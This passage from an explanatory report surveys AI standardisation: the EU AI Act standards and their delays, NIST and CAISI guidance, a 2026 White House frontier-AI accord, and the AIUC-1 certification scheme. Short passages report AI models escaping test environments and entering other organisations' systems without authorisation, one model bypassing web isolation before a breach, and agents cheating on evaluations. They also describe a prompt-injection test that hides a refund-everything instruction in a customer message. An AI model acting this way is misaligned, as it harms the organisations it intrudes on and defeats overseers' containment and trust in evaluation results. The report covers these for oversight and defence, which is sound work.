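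Suppose the software shortlists 30% of the men who apply for a job and 24% of the equally qualified women. The provider has already tried the obvious corrections, and removing the rest of the gap would make the software worse at predicting who does the job well. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on how much unfairness to individual women society should tolerate in return for better predictions. The choice of measure is also contested. A drafter could require equal shortlisting rates for men and women, or equal rates of wrongly rejecting good candidates, but software often cannot achieve both when the two groups differ.

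A risk-management or bias standard can deal with this in roughly three ways. It can set a maximum gap, which an auditor can check, but then a committee of experts decides how much discrimination is tolerable. It can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and let each provider set its own maximum, but the provider has the most to gain from a lenient one. Or it can prescribe how to reach the decision, for instance by requiring the provider to consult the people affected. The draft of EN 18286 contains an annex on such consultation, including how to estimate the impact on affected persons, but the annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

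The Commission's checklist does not resolve the difficulty and may make it worse. It gives grounds to criticise a standard for not setting a limit, which leaves providers room for arbitrary choices, and for setting one, which comes close to interpreting the law. A defender of the system can fairly answer that drafters in other fields have dealt with this tension for decades, and that the Commission checks their work before it takes effect. But that check is easier when the Act provides something firm to compare the standard with, and the Act contains very little on acceptable risk to fundamental rights.

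### The February 2025 review

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, the Commission reviewed all the draft AI Act standards together. About a dozen officials took part, from several Commission departments and the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They used the same checklist they will use for the final assessment.

According to the European Commission, the main faults were in the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. The Commission does not grade the individual drafts in its account, so readers cannot tell which were close to acceptable. A committee can fix a badly worded test in a few weeks, but disagreement about what a standard should cover, or which of two standards should contain a requirement, usually means that parts of the text must be rewritten.

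The relations between the standards matter because the legal requirements overlap. Logs, for example, are useful both for human oversight and for investigating an incident after release. If the logging standard left out an event that an overseer needed to see, a provider could follow every standard and the overseer would still not see it. The later draft of EN 18286 has an annex on how it interacts with the other harmonised standards. JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to the whole set (StandICT.eu, *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*). The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

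JTC 21 could not save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because the Commission had found that the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

### Missed deadlines and the accelerated procedure

JTC 21 had two years to develop the standards, compared with the usual three to five, according to CEN-CENELEC's slides, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*. The drafters also began before legislators had settled the Act's final wording. By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Writing them alone gave the committee more freedom to match them to the Act, but also more work.

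CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The new request of June 2025 moved the deadline to August, and they missed that too. At meetings on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted a package of measures intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional.

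The package changed both drafting and voting. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, there would be no Formal Vote. JTC 21 would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would begin preparing as soon as the first was published.

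Some of the experts protested that this weakened consensus. Their objection is understandable, because a working group normally settles its own text, but here it would only comment on a text that a smaller group had finished. The change to the vote may matter more. If a disability organisation pointed out during the enquiry that a bias test left out disabled applicants, the drafters could normally correct the test and put the corrected text to the Formal Vote. Under the accelerated procedure, the uncorrected test would go to publication after a positive enquiry vote, and the Commission could cite it before the next version was ready.

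CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the consumer, trade-union, environmental and small-business organisations with a recognised role in European standardisation, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. National bodies can also still vote down a bad draft. These safeguards preserve everyone's right to be heard but do less to preserve the chance of changing the text, because a national body that dislikes one clause in a generally useful standard must now either accept the clause or reject the whole standard. This makes the Commission's assessment more important, since it is the last point at which someone can stop a weak clause from taking legal effect.

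EN 18286 was the first standard to be finished. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* described it as a text developed in Europe that had overtaken the joint international draft on logging, which had reached consensus but was still waiting for its ballot. The national bodies' formal approval vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Because EN 18286 went through that vote, it does not show what happens when a text skips it.

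### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The delay led the EU to change the law. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start two or three years after the Act entered into force in August 2024, according to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The 2026 amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first group of duties would have begun.

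| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, so the dates might have been postponed even if the standards had been finished on time. The duties never legally depended on the standards, and providers could have complied without them, but the legislators judged that this would have cost companies too much. Their reasoning is understandable, but it meant that a private committee's timetable affected when people would receive protections that parliamentarians had already voted for.

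The delay will have a lasting effect because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If the applicant-ranking software goes on sale in November 2027, its provider can keep selling the unchanged version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the software would have had to meet them from its first day on sale. Few AI products stay the same for long, so updates may limit this effect, but providers will have a reason to argue that each update is minor.

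The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the legislators change the law a second time. The Omnibus also adds to the committee's future work, because the Commission must request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and sectoral product laws together. These should build on the AI Act standards that are still missing.

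### What was published and cited by December 2026

EN 18286 is the only standard known to have completed the route to legal effect. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication. The Official Journal published its reference on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, European Parliament Research listed all the other requested standards as still in development.

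The table matches the ten subjects with the main documents named in *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authority. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Main document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, on quality and governance; prEN 18283, on bias | In development |
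| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | No major draft has it in its title | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published and cited |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

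The same overview lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, which makes the programme look further along than it is. The published ones include technical reports on conformity assessment, data governance and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. None of these gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. Several of the unfinished documents are also outside the ten subjects, including a method for evaluating AI's environmental impact, a classification of computer-vision tasks and a technical report on assessing impact on fundamental rights.

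The one citation has had little practical effect so far, because Article 17, on quality management, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and no provider yet needs a presumption that it complies. It is also unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17, since the Act's presumption clause refers to the essential requirements for systems in Articles 9 to 15. The Omnibus refers to a presumption for both groups of duties but leaves the original clause unchanged, and a court may have to decide whether that is enough. The Official Journal cites no standard for Articles 9 to 15, which govern how an AI system must perform.

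## NIST guidance and company-written standards in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Europe's harmonised standards, so a company gains no presumption of compliance with a federal AI law by following an AI standard. Guidance from NIST, a government agency, and the rules AI companies write for themselves matter more. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the agency also drafts material that private standards bodies can turn into standards. In September 2026, six AI companies agreed with the White House on what their own rules should cover.

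NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and cannot license or fine AI developers. It usually publishes a draft, takes written comments and revises the text, but nobody votes. If 50 companies asked NIST to delete a paragraph and one university asked to keep it, the staff could side with the university. The agency answers to the Secretary of Commerce, so a new administration can change its guidance much faster than it could change an ISO standard. A NIST document gains force when somebody else adopts it, for example in a procurement contract or one of the state laws that refer to NIST's risk framework.

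### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published that framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. It groups the work of handling AI risk into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility and build the habits on which the other functions depend.
- Map: establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
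- Measure: test for the risks found in mapping and track them over time.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, act on them and respond when something goes wrong.

The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome, such as clear lines of responsibility for AI risk. A companion playbook suggests ways to achieve these outcomes.

The hypothetical developer of the biology model, whose safeguards block 83% of dangerous requests, could apply all four functions. Under Govern, it would name the manager who can stop a release. Under Map, it would record that a novice might seek help making a biological weapon, and under Measure, it would obtain the 83% figure. Under Manage, it would have to decide whether 83% is enough, and the framework gives no number to compare it with. NIST deliberately left risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear, to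 the user. The framework advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them sufficiently, but the developer itself judges whether it can.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the same decision to the company, but it contains requirements that an auditor can check. Because the AI RMF has no such requirements, a company can pursue as many of its outcomes as it likes and still truthfully say it uses the framework. The framework is therefore easy to adopt, but outsiders learn little from a company's claim to have adopted it.

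The framework may soon change, because the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work. The agency's main AI web page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), which took that name in 2026, still linked to the framework at the end of September, and also to a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure. NIST does not appear to have published the revision, so companies are still using the existing version. The deletions need not affect the framework's four functions, but a developer mapping a chatbot's risks would have fewer reminders that the chatbot might spread false claims about an election.

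### Zero Drafts

A "zero draft" is a text that NIST writes before any standards body has started a project on the subject. People working on AI standards had repeatedly told NIST that the standards were needed quickly and that a wider range of people should help write them. These aims conflict, because more participants usually means more time. NIST's pilot project tries to meet both by gathering opinions early, before the formal procedure begins:

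1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to tackle first, how to limit them and what existing material to use.
2. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper or outline and takes comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard. The body can refuse the proposal, and NIST expects the text to change if the body accepts it.

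The pilot covers documentation and testing, two of the four topics that NIST first offered. If NIST extends the project, it may return to the other two, which are terms for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has advanced furthest. NIST released it on 30 July 2026. It covers the documents that developers publish about their models and datasets, and lists the information each document should or could contain. Anyone could comment by email until 16 September, and every submission became part of the public record. NIST called the next revision "possibly final".

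The drafters have power because they decide whether each field goes on the "should" list or the "could" list. Suppose one field held the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that left it blank would be departing from NIST's guidance if the field were on the "should" list, but not if it were on the "could" list. A safety organisation that disliked NIST's decision could email NIST, which would decide whether to move the field. After the handover, the organisation would have to persuade a working group or a national body instead.

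Whoever writes the first text of a standard gains influence, because everyone else must argue for changes to it, and in ISO/IEC a project's scope is hard to widen later. NIST benefits most directly. It would still need a proposer such as ANSI to take a draft to SC 42, and other countries could vote the proposal down. But if they accepted it, their experts would start from an American text. The government has noticed this advantage. NIST's slides list Zero Drafts under the AI Action Plan's instruction to use the US position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation.

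The people NIST listens to gain influence too. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, lists four channels for input: email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a coordination group on AI standards and NIST's own AI consortium. A university laboratory that could never afford years of committee meetings can send an email, but a large company can do that and also speak at a listening session and take part in the consortium. The project therefore makes it easier to be heard without making everyone's influence equal. NIST's description of the process includes neither a vote nor a duty to answer each comment, both of which ISO/IEC committees have.

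It is too early to say whether the project saves time. NIST created the project's web page in March 2025 and released the first full draft almost 17 months later. A standards body would then have to follow its own procedure. If its members accepted most of the text, they could move through the early stages quickly. If they reopened the main questions, NIST would have added a stage to the process.

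The second zero draft, on testing, was still an outline at the end of July 2026. It is planned as a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, and it will not focus on specific test methods. Even if a standards body adopted it, developers would still lack a common test for dangerous capabilities.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

NIST's centre for work on the most capable models has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

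The last change fits an executive order of 29 September 2026 which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, points out that the new term covers AI in general, so it does not mean that a system surpasses human abilities. The removal of "safety" from the centre's name in 2025 therefore matters more than the adoption of "super intelligence" in 2026.

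The consortium attached to the centre has changed in a similar way. NIST launched it in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, to help develop guidelines for red teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and safety. The AI Action Plan changed its purpose to establishing measurement science that would identify techniques and metrics "to promote the development of AI", although better measurement can also serve safety. By March 2026 it was called the NIST AI Consortium and had more than 290 member organisations, and NIST was planning a "re-envisioned" version.

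### Whether the content has moved away from safety

CAISI's new name and mission statement suggest a shift away from protecting the public, but they are weak evidence because an agency can rewrite both without changing its daily work. The five focus areas that NIST listed for CAISI in March 2026 were adoption of AI in the US economy, adoption of US AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of US AI from adversaries. Protecting the public from harmful models was not listed, except as far as secure deployment covers it.

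The centre's technical work has changed less. In the same slides, NIST describes testing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities with both peaceful and hostile uses. CAISI chaired a task force on these dangers that included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. Agreements with frontier developers gave CAISI access to models before and after release, and waived the usual terms of service so that its testers could try to break the models' safeguards.

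Some of CAISI's work is safety research on newer dangers, although the centre's name does not include the word "safety". CAISI built an imitation of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working there. It also built an automated system that keeps improving its attacks, because fixed tests often overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. CAISI also studied how agents cheat on evaluations to score higher. In the autumn of 2026, according to NIST's list of its output, the centre published key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

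The changes go beyond names. The order to remove misinformation and diversity from the AI RMF narrows the range of harms that NIST's guidance covers. The public also sees less of what CAISI learns about American models, though CAISI may know as much about them as AISI did. AISI published results of pre-release tests of American models that it ran jointly with its British counterpart. Since CAISI's creation, the evaluations of named models that NIST lists have mostly been of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the agreements with frontier developers provide for confidential sharing of results.

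Third, the guidance has shifted from what developers should do to how to measure. AISI's second draft of its misuse risk guidelines, from January 2025, covered how developers should plan for and limit misuse of their models, including before release. The main guidelines since then cover automated evaluations, statistical analysis of the results and monitoring after release. The practices for handling incidents are an exception, and in March 2026 NIST was also planning guidelines on securing agents.

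The centre's latest draft guide, SP 2400-801, also concerns measurement. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, NIST asks for comments on the draft by 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference that access to a model makes to what people can achieve. To measure it, researchers might give the same laboratory planning task to two groups of 100 novices, one with the model and one with only ordinary internet access. If 30 people in the first group succeeded and 10 in the second, the uplift would be 20 percentage points.

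The result depends heavily on the study's design. Novices who had never used the model before might miss abilities that a determined attacker would find, and an easy task could hide the uplift because both groups would succeed. Shared testing practices would make it harder for a developer to choose a design that makes its model look safer. Even with better measurement, somebody would still have to decide whether a 20-point uplift is an acceptable risk for release.

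On balance, NIST has narrowed what it means by safety rather than abandoned it. It still takes security threats seriously but pays less attention to social harms than it did. The wider administration has also shown concern about dangerous models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns. By September, however, the White House had settled on an agreement that left the companies in charge of their own checks.

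### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The document is short, with one page of text and one of signatures. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of controls and audits:

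1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
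4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later, and committed to them whether or not that happens.

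The words about hacking were a response to recent events. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

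The Accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. The table lists the commitments, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and the main questions each leaves open. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

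| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | How independent the auditor must be, when the audit must finish and who may read the report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
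| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What the minimum is, and whether outsiders may see it |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check that the company is complying | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work before the standards are settled. The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting by the deadline.

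The Accord's minimum internal standards are the closest it comes to standard-setting, but they lack most of the features of a technical standard. Each company writes its own and does not have to publish it or get outside approval. An unpublished standard cannot serve as a common reference, because other developers cannot follow it and customers cannot compare products against it.

### What "operating as intended" leaves undefined

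Under the Accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. The company decides what is intended, so it could get a clean report by setting a low standard. Suppose one company's internal standard requires its safeguards to block 80% of dangerous biology requests, and a competitor's requires 99%. The auditors run identical tests and find that the first company blocks 83% and the second 97%. The first company's controls pass and the second's fail, although the second company's model is much safer in this respect.

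A good auditor might still criticise the 80% figure, and a board might listen, but the Accord gives neither of them an alternative figure to cite. It also does not specify how capable a model must be to count as a frontier model, what makes a control "robust" or what kind of problem must delay a release. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it does not list records and procedures for every auditor to look for.

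### The case for the Accord

Its strongest advantage is speed. The first deadlines come only about three months after the signing, whereas ISO/IEC and European standards usually take years. A model that can help someone attack a computer network is dangerous even before a committee agrees how to test it, so an imperfect control now may prevent more harm than a better one in three years.

The Accord also directly addresses frontier models, the systems that cause most concern, whereas European and ISO/IEC standards have barely covered them. Its scope includes biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to other systems. Each company can design controls for its own models and change them when it finds a new weakness, without waiting for a vote. This flexibility is valuable because a test from last year may no longer be hard enough.

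The fourth layer could matter more than its brief wording suggests. Safety staff may lose an argument with managers who want to release a product, but under the Accord they and the auditors report to a committee of non-executive directors, who would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them. Zuckerberg defended the agreement as a start that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Getting six competitors to accept even the principle of an outside audit was an achievement, because a later law could build on it.

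### The case against the Accord

The main objection is that there is no common text. Six companies may produce six sets of minimum standards, and the Accord provides no way to tell which is the strictest. A developer that set demanding standards for itself would have to delay releases, while a less careful competitor could advertise that it too had met its commitments.

The Accord also contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that falsely claimed in public to have hired an auditor might face a case under consumer-protection law. But the Accord sends the auditor's findings to the board committee and does not require the company to publish them, so a company that released a model despite a critical report would face only criticism from its own board, and from the public if the report leaked.

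The accord may change little in practice, because the companies that signed it already had several of the measures in place. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) gives an example of how such measures can fail. OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate a model from the web, but the model bypassed it and was then involved in a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. A promise to have controls would not have prevented that. An outside auditor might have found the weakness beforehand, so the third layer offers more than the first, provided the auditor can examine the controls in depth.

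The people behind the agreement disagree about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Much depends on the regular meetings, which could produce a shared minimum with common tests and so answer the main objection. A proposed self-regulatory organisation could take the idea further. But the Accord gives nobody outside the six companies a right to see a draft or comment on it. A common text would be easier to compare and enforce, but the companies it governed would have chosen how strict to make it.

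## Private certification schemes for AI

The White House Accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors but sets no common standard for them to audit against. In the wider market, companies can already buy both a standard and an audit against it. Insurers, trade associations and non-profits write these standards outside the formal standards bodies, and each standard's owner decides what it contains. The owner may consult hundreds of experts, but no national body can vote the draft down. Without that vote, a private scheme can respond to a new kind of attack within months.

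### Owners and funders

The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance against their failures. (Agents carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system, rather than only answering questions.) Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million in seed funding. AIUC drafts the standard with a consortium of corporate security chiefs. The consortium had more than 60 members when the audit firm Schellman announced its accreditation, and more than 250 by August 2026, according to KPMG (2026). Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the members. A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026) adds Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and a law firm as technical contributors. Neither list includes a group that represents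 consumers or workers.

Three industry associations also publish documents on AI safety or security, for different purposes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its staff and experts from its member companies write reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks. The Forum does not issue certificates, so its influence depends on how much of the reports its members adopt in their own safety policies.

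MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts, many of them secret, in 12 categories of hazard, including weapons of mass destruction. Grades are based mostly on comparison with a set of reference models. A model earns "very good" if its rate of unacceptable answers is less than half theirs. If theirs were 2%, a model at 0.8% would earn "very good" and one at 2.5% would earn "good". The top grade requires a rate below 0.1%, and no model had reached it at launch. AILuminate has the numerical thresholds that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, but a grade does not oblige a developer to hold back a model.

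The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit with corporate members and volunteer drafters. It publishes a long catalogue of security controls for AI and runs a public registry where companies list their certificates. Since June 2026, companies in the registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries.

ForHumanity and the AI Standards Lab are smaller and are not run by large companies. ForHumanity's volunteers write detailed audit criteria, which auditors can license. The AI Standards Lab writes text for other bodies to use, including a 2024 catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. A group like this can write text about a neglected danger for a committee to adopt, but the text has no force unless another body includes it in a standard.

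| Owner | Who drafts | Who pays | How the text changes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | The company, with its consortium | Investors and certified companies | Quarterly updates | Certified companies include Cursor, Harvey and KPMG |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff and members' experts | Member companies | New reports | No certificates to count |
| MLCommons | Working groups of companies and academics | Mainly members | New versions of the benchmark | More than a dozen models graded at launch |
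| Cloud Security Alliance | Volunteers and staff | Members, training and certification fees | New versions of the catalogue | A public registry of companies |
| ForHumanity | Volunteers | Donations, training and licences | Revised criteria | Little public evidence of completed audits |
| AI Standards Lab | A small team of researchers | Mainly grants | New drafts offered to other bodies | Depends on the bodies that take up its text |

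Evidence that companies are adopting AIUC-1 comes mainly from announcements. KPMG's announcement names Fin and Lovable as well as the companies in the table, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the software company BlackLine joined them in November. Companies rarely announce failed attempts, so these lists don't show how hard the test is to pass.

### How AIUC-1 works

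AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes what each covers:

- Data and privacy: policies on customer data, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training.
- Security: adversarial testing, access controls and defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads).
- Safety: outside testing and human review of harmful outputs.
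- Reliability: tests for invented facts and for unauthorised use of tools.
- Accountability: named owners, approval procedures and plans for failures.
- Society: guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security.

Suppose a travel company wants a certificate for an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The company first decides which agent, tools and data the assessment will cover. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it close the gaps. AIUC then runs test attacks on the agent, such as sending a customer message with a hidden instruction to refund every booking. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent and the company's controls meet the standard. Sigman, who works for Schellman, says the process takes most organisations about four to eight weeks.

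The testing is the main improvement over ISO/IEC 42001, which an organisation can meet without anyone attacking its model. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must undergo thousands of adversarial prompts. KPMG reports more than 900 technical tests of its own certified agent, but its announcement does not include the number of tests the agent failed or the number of failures the standard permits. The severity of any failures also matters. Ten successful attacks out of 900 would be more dangerous if the agent issued refunds than if it gave rude replies.

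AIUC repeats the tests every quarter between annual audits. If the travel company replaced the model inside its agent a month after certification, a yearly audit might miss the change for 11 months, but a quarterly test should find any new weakness within about three. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer still has to ask for the latest results.

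The standard also changes quarterly, so it can cover new attacks far faster than an ISO standard can. But a buyer comparing a certificate from January with one from October may be comparing different requirements.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit for certification. Our travel company could certify its well-behaved booking assistant and leave out an experimental agent that negotiates with hotels, and a hurried customer might not notice the omission.

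### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations present their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination that the AICPA created for companies that handle other companies' data. The company describes its system and its controls, such as a rule that only six employees can open the customer database. An accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion on whether they are suitable and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period of months. Many large American customers already ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so AIUC-1 can now reach these customers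 through a report they already request.

The combination is sensible because each half covers something the other leaves out. The accountant would find that a dismissed employee could still log in, but would not normally try to trick the agent into issuing refunds. AIUC's testers would try to trick the agent, but would not normally check for old logins. Accountants also work under professional rules, and a firm that breaks them can lose its licence. AIUC itself accredits AIUC-1's auditors, whereas a national accreditation body can accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

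### What an insurer's money adds

AIUC's founders justify the scheme with the history of insurance. In Fortune, they cite Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurance company, the crash tests that car insurers developed, and the electrical testing of UL, which grew out of the insurance industry. An insurer that pays for fires has a reason to find out which wiring causes them. Because it sees claims from many customers, it can also learn which precautions work.

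A hypothetical example shows how this might restrain a certifier. Suppose AIUC charges $30,000 for a certificate and $40,000 for a one-year policy that pays $1 million if an agent fails. If a careful company's agent has a 2% chance of failing that year, the expected payout is $20,000, well below the $70,000 AIUC collects. If a careless company's agent has a 10% chance, the expected payout is $100,000, and AIUC would lose $30,000 on average by certifying and insuring it. An ordinary auditor, which only collects a fee, faces no such loss unless a client sues or its reputation suffers.

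The argument depends on who bears the loss. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman auditor, says the insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London insurance market and that the tester therefore has "skin in the game". But if underwriters at Lloyd's carried most of the risk, they would have the strongest reason to want strict tests, and losses would affect AIUC mainly through worse terms in later years. AIUC also lacks this incentive when a company buys the certificate without the policy.

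An insurer can protect itself without making anyone safer. In the example, it could charge the careless company $120,000 for the policy and make a profit even if the agent stayed the same, though the higher price would give the company a reason to improve. The insurer could also exclude a particular kind of failure from the policy. The danger would then remain, and the insurer would have no financial reason to reduce it.

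The analogy with cars also has a weakness. Insurers fund the American institute that rates cars in crash tests, the institute buys most of the cars itself, and manufacturers do not choose whether to be rated. AIUC's customers come to it, choose which agent to submit and pay for the result, so its scheme is more like UL's than the crash tests.

### Harms that the policy leaves out

Insurance covers some harm to outsiders. If the travel agent's bad advice left a family stranded and a court held the company liable, a liability policy could pay the family's claim. Insurance falls short when harm leads to no claim, or to a claim far larger than the policy's limit.

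Suppose a failure would cause $50 million of damage to the public, and a test would cut its yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The test would be worth $50,000 a year to the public, but it would save an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 million only $1,000 a year. If the test cost $10,000, it would be worthwhile for the public but not for the insurer. The gap between the public's benefit and the insurer's is widest for the catastrophes that worry frontier developers most, because these catastrophes are rare and their damage would exceed any realistic policy limit.

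Other harms cost the insurer nothing because nobody can trace them or sue over them. An agent that posts thousands of misleading product reviews may harm each reader slightly, but no reader will go to court over it. Some damaging conduct is also lawful. A certifier guided by insurance claims would learn little about either kind of harm.

AIUC-1 does try to address more than claims, since its society domain covers cyberattacks and national security. But Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls in the safety and society domains. A company might meet a misuse control with a written policy, whereas for prompt injection its system would have to withstand an attack. The sales material focuses mostly on risks to the company and its customers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends certification for customer-facing agents "where brand is on the line" and for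 agents that handle confidential data or critical workflows.

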